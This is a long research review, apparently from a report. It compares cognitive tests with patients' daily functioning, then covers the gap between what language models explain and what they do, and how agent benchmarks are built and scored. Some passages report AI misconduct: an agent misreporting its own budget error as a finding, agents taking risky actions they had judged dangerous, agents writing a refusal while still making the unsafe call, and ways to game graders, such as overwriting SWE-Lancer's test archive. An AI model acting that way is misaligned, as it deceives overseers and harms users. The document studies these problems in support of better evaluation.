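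Across 156 statistical models from 68 papers, covering many kinds of patient, cognition explained 21% of the variance in daily functioning on average. The median was about 16%, and the range was 0% to 78%. *Development of a model* also cites Royall and colleagues for a figure below 8%. How much a test appears to explain depends partly on what else is in the model. If a memory test and an executive test overlap, a model that includes both shows only what each adds to the other. In the same 156 models, a single executive measure added 6.5% on average and a single memory measure added 1.9%.

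The share was much higher, 53% on average, in eight models that predicted patients' capacity to make decisions. Clinicians usually judge this capacity by interviewing the patient, so the outcome is partly verbal, which may be why the tests predicted it so well.

Explaining 23% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48. If test scores and daily functioning follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that someone in the top half on the test is also in the top half on functioning is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. For r = 0.48, this is about 66%.

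The formula comes from geometry. With both measures in standard units, functioning equals r times the test score plus √(1 − r²) times everything else that matters, which is independent of the test. If each person is plotted with the test score on one axis and "everything else" on the other, the cloud of points is equally dense in every direction. People in the top half on the test fill half the plane. People in the top half on functioning also fill half the plane, rotated from the first half by the angle whose cosine is r, or about 61 degrees here. The two halves overlap in a wedge of 180 − 61 = 119 degrees, so 119/180, or 66%, of people in the top half on the test are also in the top half on functioning.

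| Share of variance | Correlation | Chance that someone in the top half on the test is in the top half on functioning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 8% | 0.28 | 59% |
| 16% | 0.40 | 63% |
| 23% | 0.48 | 66% |
| 37% | 0.61 | 71% |

At 23%, then, about one in three people with an above-average test score functions below average. A low score is not decisive either. Someone one standard deviation below the mean on the test still has about a 29% chance of functioning better than average. A correlation of 0.48 is useful for comparing large groups, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular person can live alone. (The same conversion applies to correlations between AI benchmarks.)

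Much of the remaining variance in daily functioning is related to things cognitive tests do not measure. *Influencing factors on instrumental activities of daily living functioning in people with mild cognitive disorder* (2022) reports a model that included physical abilities and personal circumstances and explained 75% of the variance. Mobility, balance, education and attention had the largest effects. The 75% figure is probably optimistic, because a model fitted to one sample usually predicts less well for new people. Even if the figure were accurate, 17% of the people predicted to be in the top half for daily functioning would be in the bottom half.

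### Apraxia and independence after stroke

The link is weaker still in one of the larger studies of skilled action after stroke, which *The tool in the brain* (Bieńkiewicz, Brandi and colleagues, 2014) reviews. In that study, 635 patients had to assemble a torch and switch it on. Their scores correlated at 0.29 with the Barthel Index, which measures basic self-care such as feeding and dressing, and at 0.32 with the Nottingham Extended ADL scale, which also covers activities such as housework and getting about outdoors. These correlations correspond to 8% and 10% of the variance. By the formula above, a patient in the top half on the torch task would have about a 60% chance of being in the top half on either scale.

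Assembling a torch is an ordinary household job, so the task resembles daily life closely, but it predicts scores on these two scales only modestly. One reason is that a stroke can also cause paralysis, loss of part of the visual field or neglect of one side of space. Bieńkiewicz and colleagues write that such problems contribute substantially to dependence and can be hard to separate from apraxia. Someone with a perfect score on the torch task may still be unable to get dressed because one arm does not move.

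Early measures of daily function predict later function more directly. Bieńkiewicz and colleagues report that Barthel scores from about the first three weeks after a stroke accurately predicted which patients would have lost independence at six months.

An early apraxia score is still useful, because the disorder often lasts. In one group in the review, 88% of the patients diagnosed with apraxia early on still had it 20 weeks after the first assessment. Watching patients in ordinary situations also reveals problems. When researchers filmed ten patients with left-hemisphere strokes at lunch on a hospital ward, only four prepared for the meal and only two completed all the stages of preparing, eating and clearing up. All the healthy people of similar age prepared for the meal, and 80% cleared up. The patients also used less cutlery than the healthy people.

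These observations are relevant to the claim that patients who fail a task on request will manage it at home, where the setting prompts them. Rapcsak's patient, who built model aeroplanes, did manage at home. In 2014, however, Bieńkiewicz and colleagues concluded that the general claim had plenty of theoretical support but no scientific evidence yet. They also point out that patients who have forgotten what an object is for can sometimes infer its use from its shape, but not if it is a capsule coffee machine or a tablet. A home full of such devices may give a patient fewer cues than one with kettles and candles.

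### Weak measures and a vague term

How well test scores predict daily life depends on how researchers measure daily life. They often use questionnaires filled in by the patient or a relative. McAlister and colleagues found that cognition explained 28% of the variance in reports from relatives and other informants, but 21% in patients' own reports. Informants may notice failures that patients are unaware of, which would make their reports the better measure and the true link stronger than patients' answers suggest. Knowing the diagnosis may also influence informants' reports, which would exaggerate the link. The results depended relatively little on whether researchers used questionnaires or watched people perform tasks, which is slight evidence against this second explanation.

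A study can understate how closely test scores track daily functioning if its participants are too similar. Studies of mild cognitive impairment, for example, leave out both healthy people and people with dementia. Suppose the correlation between a test and daily functioning is 0.6 in the whole population, and a study recruits people whose test scores vary only half as much. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the correlation in the study falls to about 0.35, and the share of variance in functioning that the test explains falls from 36% to 12%. The test would still separate healthy people from those with dementia, but a clinician who sees only patients from the narrow group has to work with the lower figure.

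Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, object to the term "ecological validity". The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced it to mean the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses, such as an image on the retina, and the object in the world that the cue indicates. He used a separate term, "representative design", for sampling tasks and situations from the setting to which a researcher wants to generalise. Later writers merged the two ideas. Holleman and colleagues complain that researchers now use "ecological validity" to dismiss experiments as artificial without saying what they mean by it or how they have judged it. They think researchers should instead specify the context in which they want to understand people's behaviour.

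This criticism applies most clearly to verisimilitude, because a test can resemble one person's life and not another's. Antoniak and colleagues replaced buying a stamp with buying a toothbrush in their department-store test, since people post things much less than they did in 1991. Veridicality is easier to define because it is a correlation, but the outcome still has to be named, because the torch task had a slightly different correlation with each of the two scales. A clinician who took this advice would ask, for example, whether a patient's department-store score predicts her ability to do the weekly shopping alone at her own supermarket.

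## Testing whether a model can apply a procedure it explains

Researchers can use a matched test to find out whether a model's explanations predict its performance. The model explains a procedure and then applies it to new cases, and the tester scores the two parts separately. Explanation did not predict performance for patient FP, who explained how a corkscrew works and then mimed using it wrongly.

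In some matched tests, the model applies the procedure by writing an answer, so both halves are verbal tests. In others, it has to call a tool or act in a simulated world, so the second half tests execution.

### Building a matched pair

In the explaining half of a simple test, for example, the tester asks the model how to tell which of two decimals is larger and marks the answer against a checklist. A full answer would say to compare the whole-number parts, then go through the decimal places from left to right, treat missing digits as zeros, and stop at the first difference. Asking the question in ten different wordings gives a score instead of a single pass or fail.

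To test whether the model can apply the procedure, a short program picks 200 pairs of numbers and works out the right answers. The number with more digits is smaller in half of the pairs, as with 9.9 and 9.11, and larger in the other half, as with 9.2 and 9.35. A model that reads decimals like software version numbers, where 9.11 comes after 9.9, will then get half the pairs right, which is no better than guessing. The larger number should also come first in half of the pairs, in case the model favours one position.

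Each question goes in a separate session, so that the model's explanation is not in its context when it applies the rule. If the model applies the rule badly, a further run with the correct rule in the prompt can help show why. If the score rises, the model probably had not been using the rule, but if it stays low, the model more likely has trouble carrying the rule out. People should take the test too, as the healthy volunteers did in FP's case, because a low score may only mean that the cases are hard.

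The tester then reports how often the model fails on procedures it has explained correctly. Guessing between two options gives the right answer half the time, so some researchers double the error rate, which makes 0 perfect and 1 equal to guessing. A model that is right 80% of the time then has a failure rate of 0.4, which is easy to misread as 40% wrong answers.

### Zhang's "computational split-brain"

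*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) opens with the example of comparing 9.9 and 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both gave 9.11 as the larger number. Claude's stated reason was that 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place, which supports the opposite answer, and it gave 0.21 as the result of 9.11 minus 9.9. Yet both models gave correct descriptions of how to compare decimals, and Claude's description included a worked example with these same two numbers, which concluded that 9.90 was larger.

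Zhang calls this pattern "computational split-brain syndrome" and likens it to patients who can describe actions they cannot perform. The paper traces it to the way language models work:

- A model represents each piece of text by a list of numbers that reflects every context in which that text occurred in training. LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with words such as "number" and "decimal". Zhang argues that this mixture of meanings gets in the way of arithmetic.
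- The layers that have to produce the answer store patterns from training and do not implement a general method.
- Training consists of predicting the next piece of text, whether the text is an instruction or a calculation, so nothing ties the one to the other.

For the last claim, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an instruction, as an equation and as a short story containing the answer. In LLaMA2-7B-chat's internal representations, the instructions were far from the equations and stories, which were closer together. But the instructions are also worded differently and, unlike the other two, leave out the answer, so a model that only distinguished types of text would separate them too. The distance therefore does not show that the model cannot use an instruction when it calculates.

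The decimal comparisons are single examples, with no score over a set of cases. Claude's worked example also counts against a strict split between explaining a procedure and carrying it out, because the model compared the decimals correctly when the request led it to lay out the digits. One of the theoretical arguments is also mistaken, because Zhang places multiplication outside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Complexity theorists have known since the 1980s that multiplying whole numbers is in TC⁰.

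The paper's boldest claim is a prediction that, unless the architecture changes, the split will persist across model families and sizes, including in reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger matched test. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

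Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and do so consistently. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write bad haikus, so an examiner only needs to ask for the definition. They call a smallest set of questions that can rule out every human misunderstanding a keystone. Each way of understanding a concept is a function f that labels every possible example valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. A smallest set S is a keystone if any human f that agrees with f* on all of S must equal f*. A model's f may be one that no human would have. It can then agree with f* on all of S and still be wrong elsewhere, in which case passing the exam shows much less than it would for a person.

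The team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as "slant rhyme", "Pareto optimality" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, write examples under set conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. Where a model had defined the concept correctly, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The classifying figure is double the actual error rate, so the models misclassified about 27% of the examples.

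In a separate check, the team asked each model to write an example (or a non-example) of a concept and then asked it, in a new query, whether the result was an example of the concept. In the table below, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 share an underlying model. The classification and self-disagreement figures are plain error rates, with the doubling undone.

| Model | Misclassified examples | Failed to write an example | Failed to edit one | Disagreed with itself |
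|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

DeepSeek-R1 nearly always agreed with itself, as did OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which contradicted itself about 2% of the time. But R1 did no better than V3 at writing examples and did worse at editing them. Reasoning seems to have made R1's use of the concepts more consistent but not more accurate.

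The team had no human comparison group, so critics can fairly ask whether people would have passed. They answered this objection with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. Some are persuasive, such as GPT-4o explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme and then filling a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. Other tasks leave more room for dispute. In the one on biases, the models had to classify 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts can disagree about whether a post shows a particular bias.

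Mancoridis and colleagues also report a rate of 0.62 from an automated procedure in which a model writes new questions related to one it got right, answers them and grades its own answers. They call this a lower bound because a lenient grader would miss some errors. However, they also had each model write slightly wrong answers and counted a failure when the grader accepted one. So the 0.62 partly measures how well models spot small, deliberate mistakes, which is a different skill from applying a concept.

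### Choosing a button against the calculation

The most quoted figures for the knowing-doing gap come from Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They tested Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, on a gambling problem. The model sees several coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average. It has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can, so it must balance trying new buttons against pressing the best one so far.

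A standard method, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button a score equal to its average payout plus a bonus for having been tried rarely:

score = average + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses and n is the number of presses of that button. The player always presses the button with the highest score. An untried button has n = 0 and therefore an infinite score, so the player tries every button once before repeating any.

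Schmied and colleagues asked the model to write down the method, calculate the scores and act on them, in 64 separate games. They counted the working as correct if its highest-scoring button was the right one, and it was correct 87% of the time. In those cases, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, and in the remaining 21% it pressed something else. (The paper gives slightly different figures in other places, 89% for correct working and 64% for the greedy choice.)

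One printed response shows how this happened. After 11 presses, all on blue or green, the model gave blue a score of 1.17 and green 1.47. By the formula, both come to about 1.6. The model correctly gave the other buttons infinite scores, added "We'll explore these later", and then wrote that green had the highest score. So it made the mistake in its written reasoning, before it chose an action. The working still counted as correct because the grading covered only the list of scores. While any button remains untried, giving it an infinite score is enough for the working to count as correct, however bad the rest of the arithmetic is.

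The 58% also reflects one habit, putting off untried buttons. A choice counted as greedy only if it differed from the right one, and once the player has tried every button, the best of them is the right one. Every greedy error therefore came while some button was still untried. A model that puts off the untried buttons on one press is likely to do so again on the next, which can produce dozens of errors in a game. When the team made Gemma2 27B try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB itself. It could use information about the buttons once it had it, and its main weakness was in exploring.

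Schmied and colleagues tested only Gemma2 models, which date from 2024, and call for work on larger models. *Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* describes a similar gap in social settings, where models correctly inferred what others believed or wanted but then chose actions that did not fit those inferences.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave models the procedure instead of asking them to explain it. Its best-known test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles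 the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The models, which included DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. They did well with few disks and began to fail at seven or eight. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, performance did not improve and the models failed at about the same number of disks.

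The lack of improvement is less surprising if the models already knew the algorithm, which appears in many textbooks. The team therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle about swapping two rows of counters, and again the algorithm did not help. These results suggest that the models' main difficulty was carrying out the steps rather than finding the method.

Critics objected that the test ran into the models' output limits. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per move, that is more than 160,000 tokens, and the models were limited to at most 64,000. The prompt also told the models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution, which used up tokens faster. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. They also pointed out that the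 first wrong move usually came early. With eight disks, it came at around move 40 of 255, well within the limit, and models failed Checker Jumping puzzles that need only 24 moves.

Small errors build up over a long list of moves even when a model follows the method well. To check whether random variation in the output caused the failures, the team ran DeepSeek-R1 with that variation switched off. It then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% before. Random variation was therefore not the main cause, although a model can make occasional errors without it.

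In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking (2025)* objects that some of the starting positions had no solution, so a model could not have passed them. Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Most models already failed at three pairs, which need 11 moves, so the result remains after this correction.

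The most practically important reply is that models can solve the puzzle by writing code. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking (2025)* describes a preliminary test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. It concludes that the models' reasoning is intact and that they failed earlier because they had to list every move.

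A program is an exact description of a procedure that a computer then carries out. The code test therefore resembles the explaining half of a matched pair. It confirms that the models knew the method, but not whether the newer models would make fewer mistakes in writing out the moves themselves. Shojaee and colleagues compare letting the models use tools to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. The comparison is reasonable if the aim is to study the model's own reasoning. But a company that wants a job done will usually let its agent write and run code, so the failure at eight disks matters to it only for work that a program cannot do, such as a long series of judgements about customers' messages.

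### Needing a tool and calling it

A tool can make up for weak execution only if the agent calls it at the right time. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested this on four open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They first had each model answer 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions ten times each, without tools. If a model got a question wrong even once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it called it.

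The models either called a tool unnecessarily or failed to call one they needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. These two errors have very different consequences. Qwen3-8B made one or the other on 41.7% of the arithmetic problems, but nearly all of its errors were unnecessary calculator calls, and it failed to make a necessary call on only 3.5% of the problems. Llama-3.2-3B failed to make a necessary call on 39.0%.

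Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to a gap between knowing and doing. They measured knowing from a model's internal activity rather than its words, by training a probe (a simple classifier) to predict whether the model needed a tool. In most of the mismatches, the probe's prediction was right and the model did the opposite. When they used the probe to force or block tool calls on new problems, Qwen3-8B's mismatch in arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

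The model therefore contained the information, and the information was useful. It is less clear that the model "knew" it needed the tool. A long multiplication looks different from a short sum, and a probe can learn to detect that difference even if the model doesn't use it. The probe did less well on the factual questions, where hard and easy questions look much alike. Cheng and colleagues accept that their evidence about whether the model knew is only correlational.

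They also ran a version in words, which is closer to the kind of matched test described above. The models first said yes or no to whether they needed a tool, and then answered the question. Their stated judgements were poor, and Llama-3.1-8B said no to every factual question. But the models mostly did what they had said. In arithmetic, Qwen3-8B contradicted its yes-or-no answer only 2.1% of the time, and the worst of the four models did so 19.6% of the time. On the factual questions, the range was wider, from 0% to 36.4%. The models therefore failed more often by following a wrong judgement than by contradicting what they had said.

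Asking the question also changed what the models did. Qwen3-8B changed its decision about the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems, compared with the run in which it wasn't asked. A tester who puts both halves of a matched test in one session may therefore find a model more consistent than it would be in ordinary use, where users rarely ask it to assess itself first.

### Written plans and executed plans

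An agent can explain a procedure by writing a plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same 50 tasks in two forms. In the offline form, the model read a description and wrote a complete plan. In the online form, it carried out the task through tools, using some calls to inspect the situation and others to change it. A hidden formal model of each task checked every step, and one impossible action meant failure in either form.

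The best offline set-up solved 78% of the 40 tasks that had a solution, and the best online set-up solved 40%. Every model did worse when it had to act. Most failed online attempts ended with an impossible action, and the agents changed the situation far more often than they inspected it.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues designed the test so that the extra obstacles that acting usually involves could not explain worse results online than offline. An online agent could fetch the task description with a few calls, write the same plan as an offline model, and then enter it step by step. The call limit left enough room to do this with the shortest possible plan, and nothing in the simulated world changed by itself. Any agent that did this would do at least as well online as offline, provided its plan was short enough.

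The proof shows that a good strategy exists, but a model still has to adopt it. The online agents were prompted for one action at a time, which may have discouraged them from planning ahead. Some of the models were also older, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Even so, the drop from 78% to 40% on the same tasks is among the clearest results of its kind, and a difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

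In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of whether models follow their own plans. They tested three recent models: Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B. Each model wrote a plan and then worked through the task in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in view. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

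The agents usually did not keep to their plans. In their summary, Oota and colleagues say the agents did so in 22% to 45% of runs on three sets of tasks, covering a simulated household, web pages and software repairs, but their full results show only 12% for Gemma on the software repairs. On WebArena, the set of web tasks, the agents kept to their plans in 42% to 68% of runs. They kept to longer plans less often, partly because missing a single step counted as failing the whole plan. In the household tasks, Gemma kept to 92% of its shortest plans but only 5% of those with six or seven steps.

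Leaving a plan can be the right choice. An agent that planned to take a mug from the cupboard should look elsewhere if the cupboard is empty. The change in success rates is more informative. When the team replaced the general loop with software designed for the type of plan the model had declared, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, since the new design that did best on the household tasks tries several plans and keeps the most promising result.

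### Zhang's prediction and newer models

These results support a weak version of Zhang's prediction. Gaps between stating a procedure and carrying it out still appear in models from 2026, and greater size alone does not seem to remove them. Cheng and colleagues repeated their probe analysis on Llama-3.1-70B, which is much larger than the other four models. At the point where the model chooses its next word, the internal signal for needing a tool was still almost unrelated to the signal for calling one.

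The evidence is against the strong version of the claim, that the architecture makes reliable execution impossible. Gemma kept to 92% of its short household plans, and better software around an unchanged model raised success substantially. Neither would have happened if instructions could not guide execution. Agents also completed 14% of the WebArena tasks in 2023 and more than 70% in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on carrying out procedures. Zhang could reply that the claim covers only models without tools or aids to reasoning, but that would make it much less relevant to agents, which have both.

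Zhang also suggests a more precise test, checking whether a model that succeeds with familiar formats fails with new ones. A tester could do this by giving a current model the decimal test with tools switched off, using both ordinary decimals and a new format. The new format could be base seven or an invented notation that the prompt explains. If the model explained the new notation correctly and handled ordinary decimals well, but did no better than chance with the new notation, that would support Zhang's view. If it did about equally well with both, that would be evidence against the idea that it relies on stored patterns.

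### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

Safety tests often rely on what a model says, and a gap between what it says and what it does could cause direct harm. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, asked models whether actions were dangerous, such as running a command that deletes every file on a computer. The models passed more than 98% of these questions. Their scores fell by more than 23% when they had to spot the same risks in a record of an agent's actions, and as agents they avoided the risky action less than 26% of the time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern. The questions are much easier than the other two tests because they name the action and ask directly about danger, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to notice the danger unprompted. Tang and colleagues used this difference by adding a separate checker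 that described each proposed action in general terms before judging it, and their full system cut risky actions by 55.3%. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, found that agents could write a refusal and still propose the unsafe tool call, so an auditor who read only the conversation would have judged them safe.

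## Running and scoring tasks that an agent must carry out

To find out what an agent will do, a tester has to run it on a task and inspect the result. The score depends on which tasks the tester picks, what tools and budget the agent gets, how the tester checks success, how many times the agent tries each task, and whose work the agent's is compared with. A poor choice on any of these can greatly change the score or what people conclude from it.

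Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten widely used agent benchmarks. They distinguish two requirements. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means the marking gives a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

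### Choosing the tasks

To find out whether an agent can handle a shop's refunds, a tester would ideally sample past requests in the same mix that customers send. Too many simple cases raise the score, and too many disputes lower it.

Public benchmarks rarely match a particular job this well. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with a US government database of occupations and finds that they cover 924 of its 18,797 work tasks. They cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor builds benchmarks, so it has a reason to point out gaps, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss.

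Designers also tend to keep the tasks that models fail, because a benchmark that every model passes can't measure progress. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on regular work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The researchers dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Dropping easy tasks makes sense for a benchmark, but it makes the average score lower than it would be across all the work.

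An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the records unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed all of these tasks. It therefore scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. A tester can easily catch this problem by running a do-nothing agent before any real one.

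Other tasks are impossible by accident, which lowers the score. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer programs, and some of its tasks use live websites. By 2025, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the section on the Chrome browser, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the leading open-source agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. They recommend writing a program that solves each task, to prove it can be solved, and checking trial runs for odd results. For example, a task may be broken if every agent fails it even though it is easy, and agents that pass only the hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

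Developers who can retry the same tasks will also adapt their agents to them, so organisers often keep a second set hidden. A competition led by IBM researchers shows how little the public set may reveal. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to diagnose faults and plan maintenance for industrial equipment such as chillers. Every team used the same model, LLaMA-3-70B. On the planning track, teams could change only the prompt that produced the plan, and on the execution track, only the code that carried it out. They practised on 11 public scenarios, with up to 50 attempts per team. The organisers then ran each team's best submission on 11 hidden scenarios about types of equipment the teams had not seen.

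On the planning track, the average score fell from 54% to 43%, as expected after so much practice, but the public and hidden rankings still agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69. On the execution track, the average hardly changed, but the correlation between the two rankings was −0.13. The team that led the public ranking went from 8 of 11 scenarios to 5, while two other teams went from 5 to 7.

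Thirteen teams are too few to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores give no information about hidden performance. In a sample of that size, a correlation of −0.13 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. The scores also vary widely by chance, since each scenario is worth nine points and the standard error of a score on 11 tasks is about 15 points. A fairer conclusion is that 11 tasks are too few to rank teams that all use the same model. The overall winner also depended on how the scores were combined. The organisers had added a part of the score measured from 0 to 1 to parts measured from 0 to 100, so it barely affected the total. When Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scaling and track weights, a different team came first in 56% of them.

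### Tools and scaffold

An agent without the right software fails for a reason unrelated to its ability. The log usually shows repeated attempts to open a missing program, or a closing message that describes what the agent would have made. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, tests agents on real freelance projects in its Remote Labor Index. To avoid such failures, it gave the agents a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. According to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agents ran in the coding scaffolds that developers use every day, with one addition that let them take screenshots, click and type.

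Giving an agent too much access can inflate its score. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the files used for marking were in a password-protected archive on the same machine as the agent. Zhu and colleagues point out that the agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password, put in a test that always passes, and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, guards against this by keeping the test data out of the agent's reach and having a separate agent compute the scores with standard code. Its pilot runs had exposed shortcuts in the original research code.

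The choice of scaffold matters more when the scaffolds differ more. Kerboua and colleagues saw an 18-point difference for one model between a generic browser scaffold and a coding scaffold. On the Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash completed 29.5% of the tasks with each of two coding scaffolds that have similar capabilities, Codex and Claude Code. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) varied a coding agent used by 15,000 people and found that a better model raised users' satisfaction by 6% to 8%, while changes to the agent's planning and memory moved it by less than 3%. This does not contradict Kerboua and colleagues' result, because those changes were small adjustments to one scaffold and satisfaction is a different measure from task success.

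For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety also added a second agent that inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision, which improved the results. A company that runs the same model without such a reviewer should expect worse results than the published ones.

### Time and money

A limit that is too tight lowers the score, and it shows up as many runs that stop at the limit with no answer. Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small pilot experiment on other models, and it set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

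Limits differ a good deal between tests. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, allows 50 turns for a task in simulated office software and 500 for one that involves thousands of business documents. The Remote Labor Index allows up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Fable 5 scored 15.8% with three times the budget of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%. The Center for AI Safety chose the caps so that few projects would reach them, which suggests that the larger budget explains only part of the difference, but the center has not yet studied closely how spending affects scores.

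An agent tested with a generous computation budget will score higher than it would for a user who allows it less, so it helps to report the computation used next to the success rate. On the Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9% of the tasks using 10.2 million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6% with half as many, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43.4% with twice as many. Giving a single system more computation generally raises its score, with diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes the gains in most experiments as at best logarithmic, where each doubling of computation adds about the same number of points.

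### Checking the result

Lenient marking is a common reason for inflated scores. In KernelBench, models write small programs for graphics chips, and the marking software runs each one on random numbers to check its output. The software varied the numbers but never the size or memory layout of the data, so it passed programs that would fail on other sizes or layouts. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In CVE-Bench, where agents attack deliberately vulnerable websites, one attack involves making a database pause. The marking software looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by inserting the word anywhere, even if the database never paused. This inflated the scores by 32.5%.

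Scores are also too high when the check covers only what the agent was asked to change. An agent might issue the right refund but also cancel another customer's order. AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs, addresses this by checking two lists at the end of each task. The first contains the changes the agent had to make, and the second contains conditions that were true at the start and must still be true. An agent that breaks any of those conditions gets zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the required changes it made.

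Scoring can also be too strict. Many coding benchmarks reuse tests that programmers wrote for one specific fix. OpenAI warns that these tests may reject a correct solution that works differently, because the programmers never meant them as a general standard.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied whether code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough for the people who would use it. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent writes a patch, meaning a change to the code, and automated tests decide whether it passes. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, as if deciding whether to accept them. The reviewers did not know which patches came from an AI. They also reviewed 47 patches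 by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them.

To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even then, the approval rates were about 24 points below the test scores on average, and reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment assumes that reviewers were as inconsistent about the AI patches as about the human ones. That may not be true, but there is a gap with or without the adjustment.

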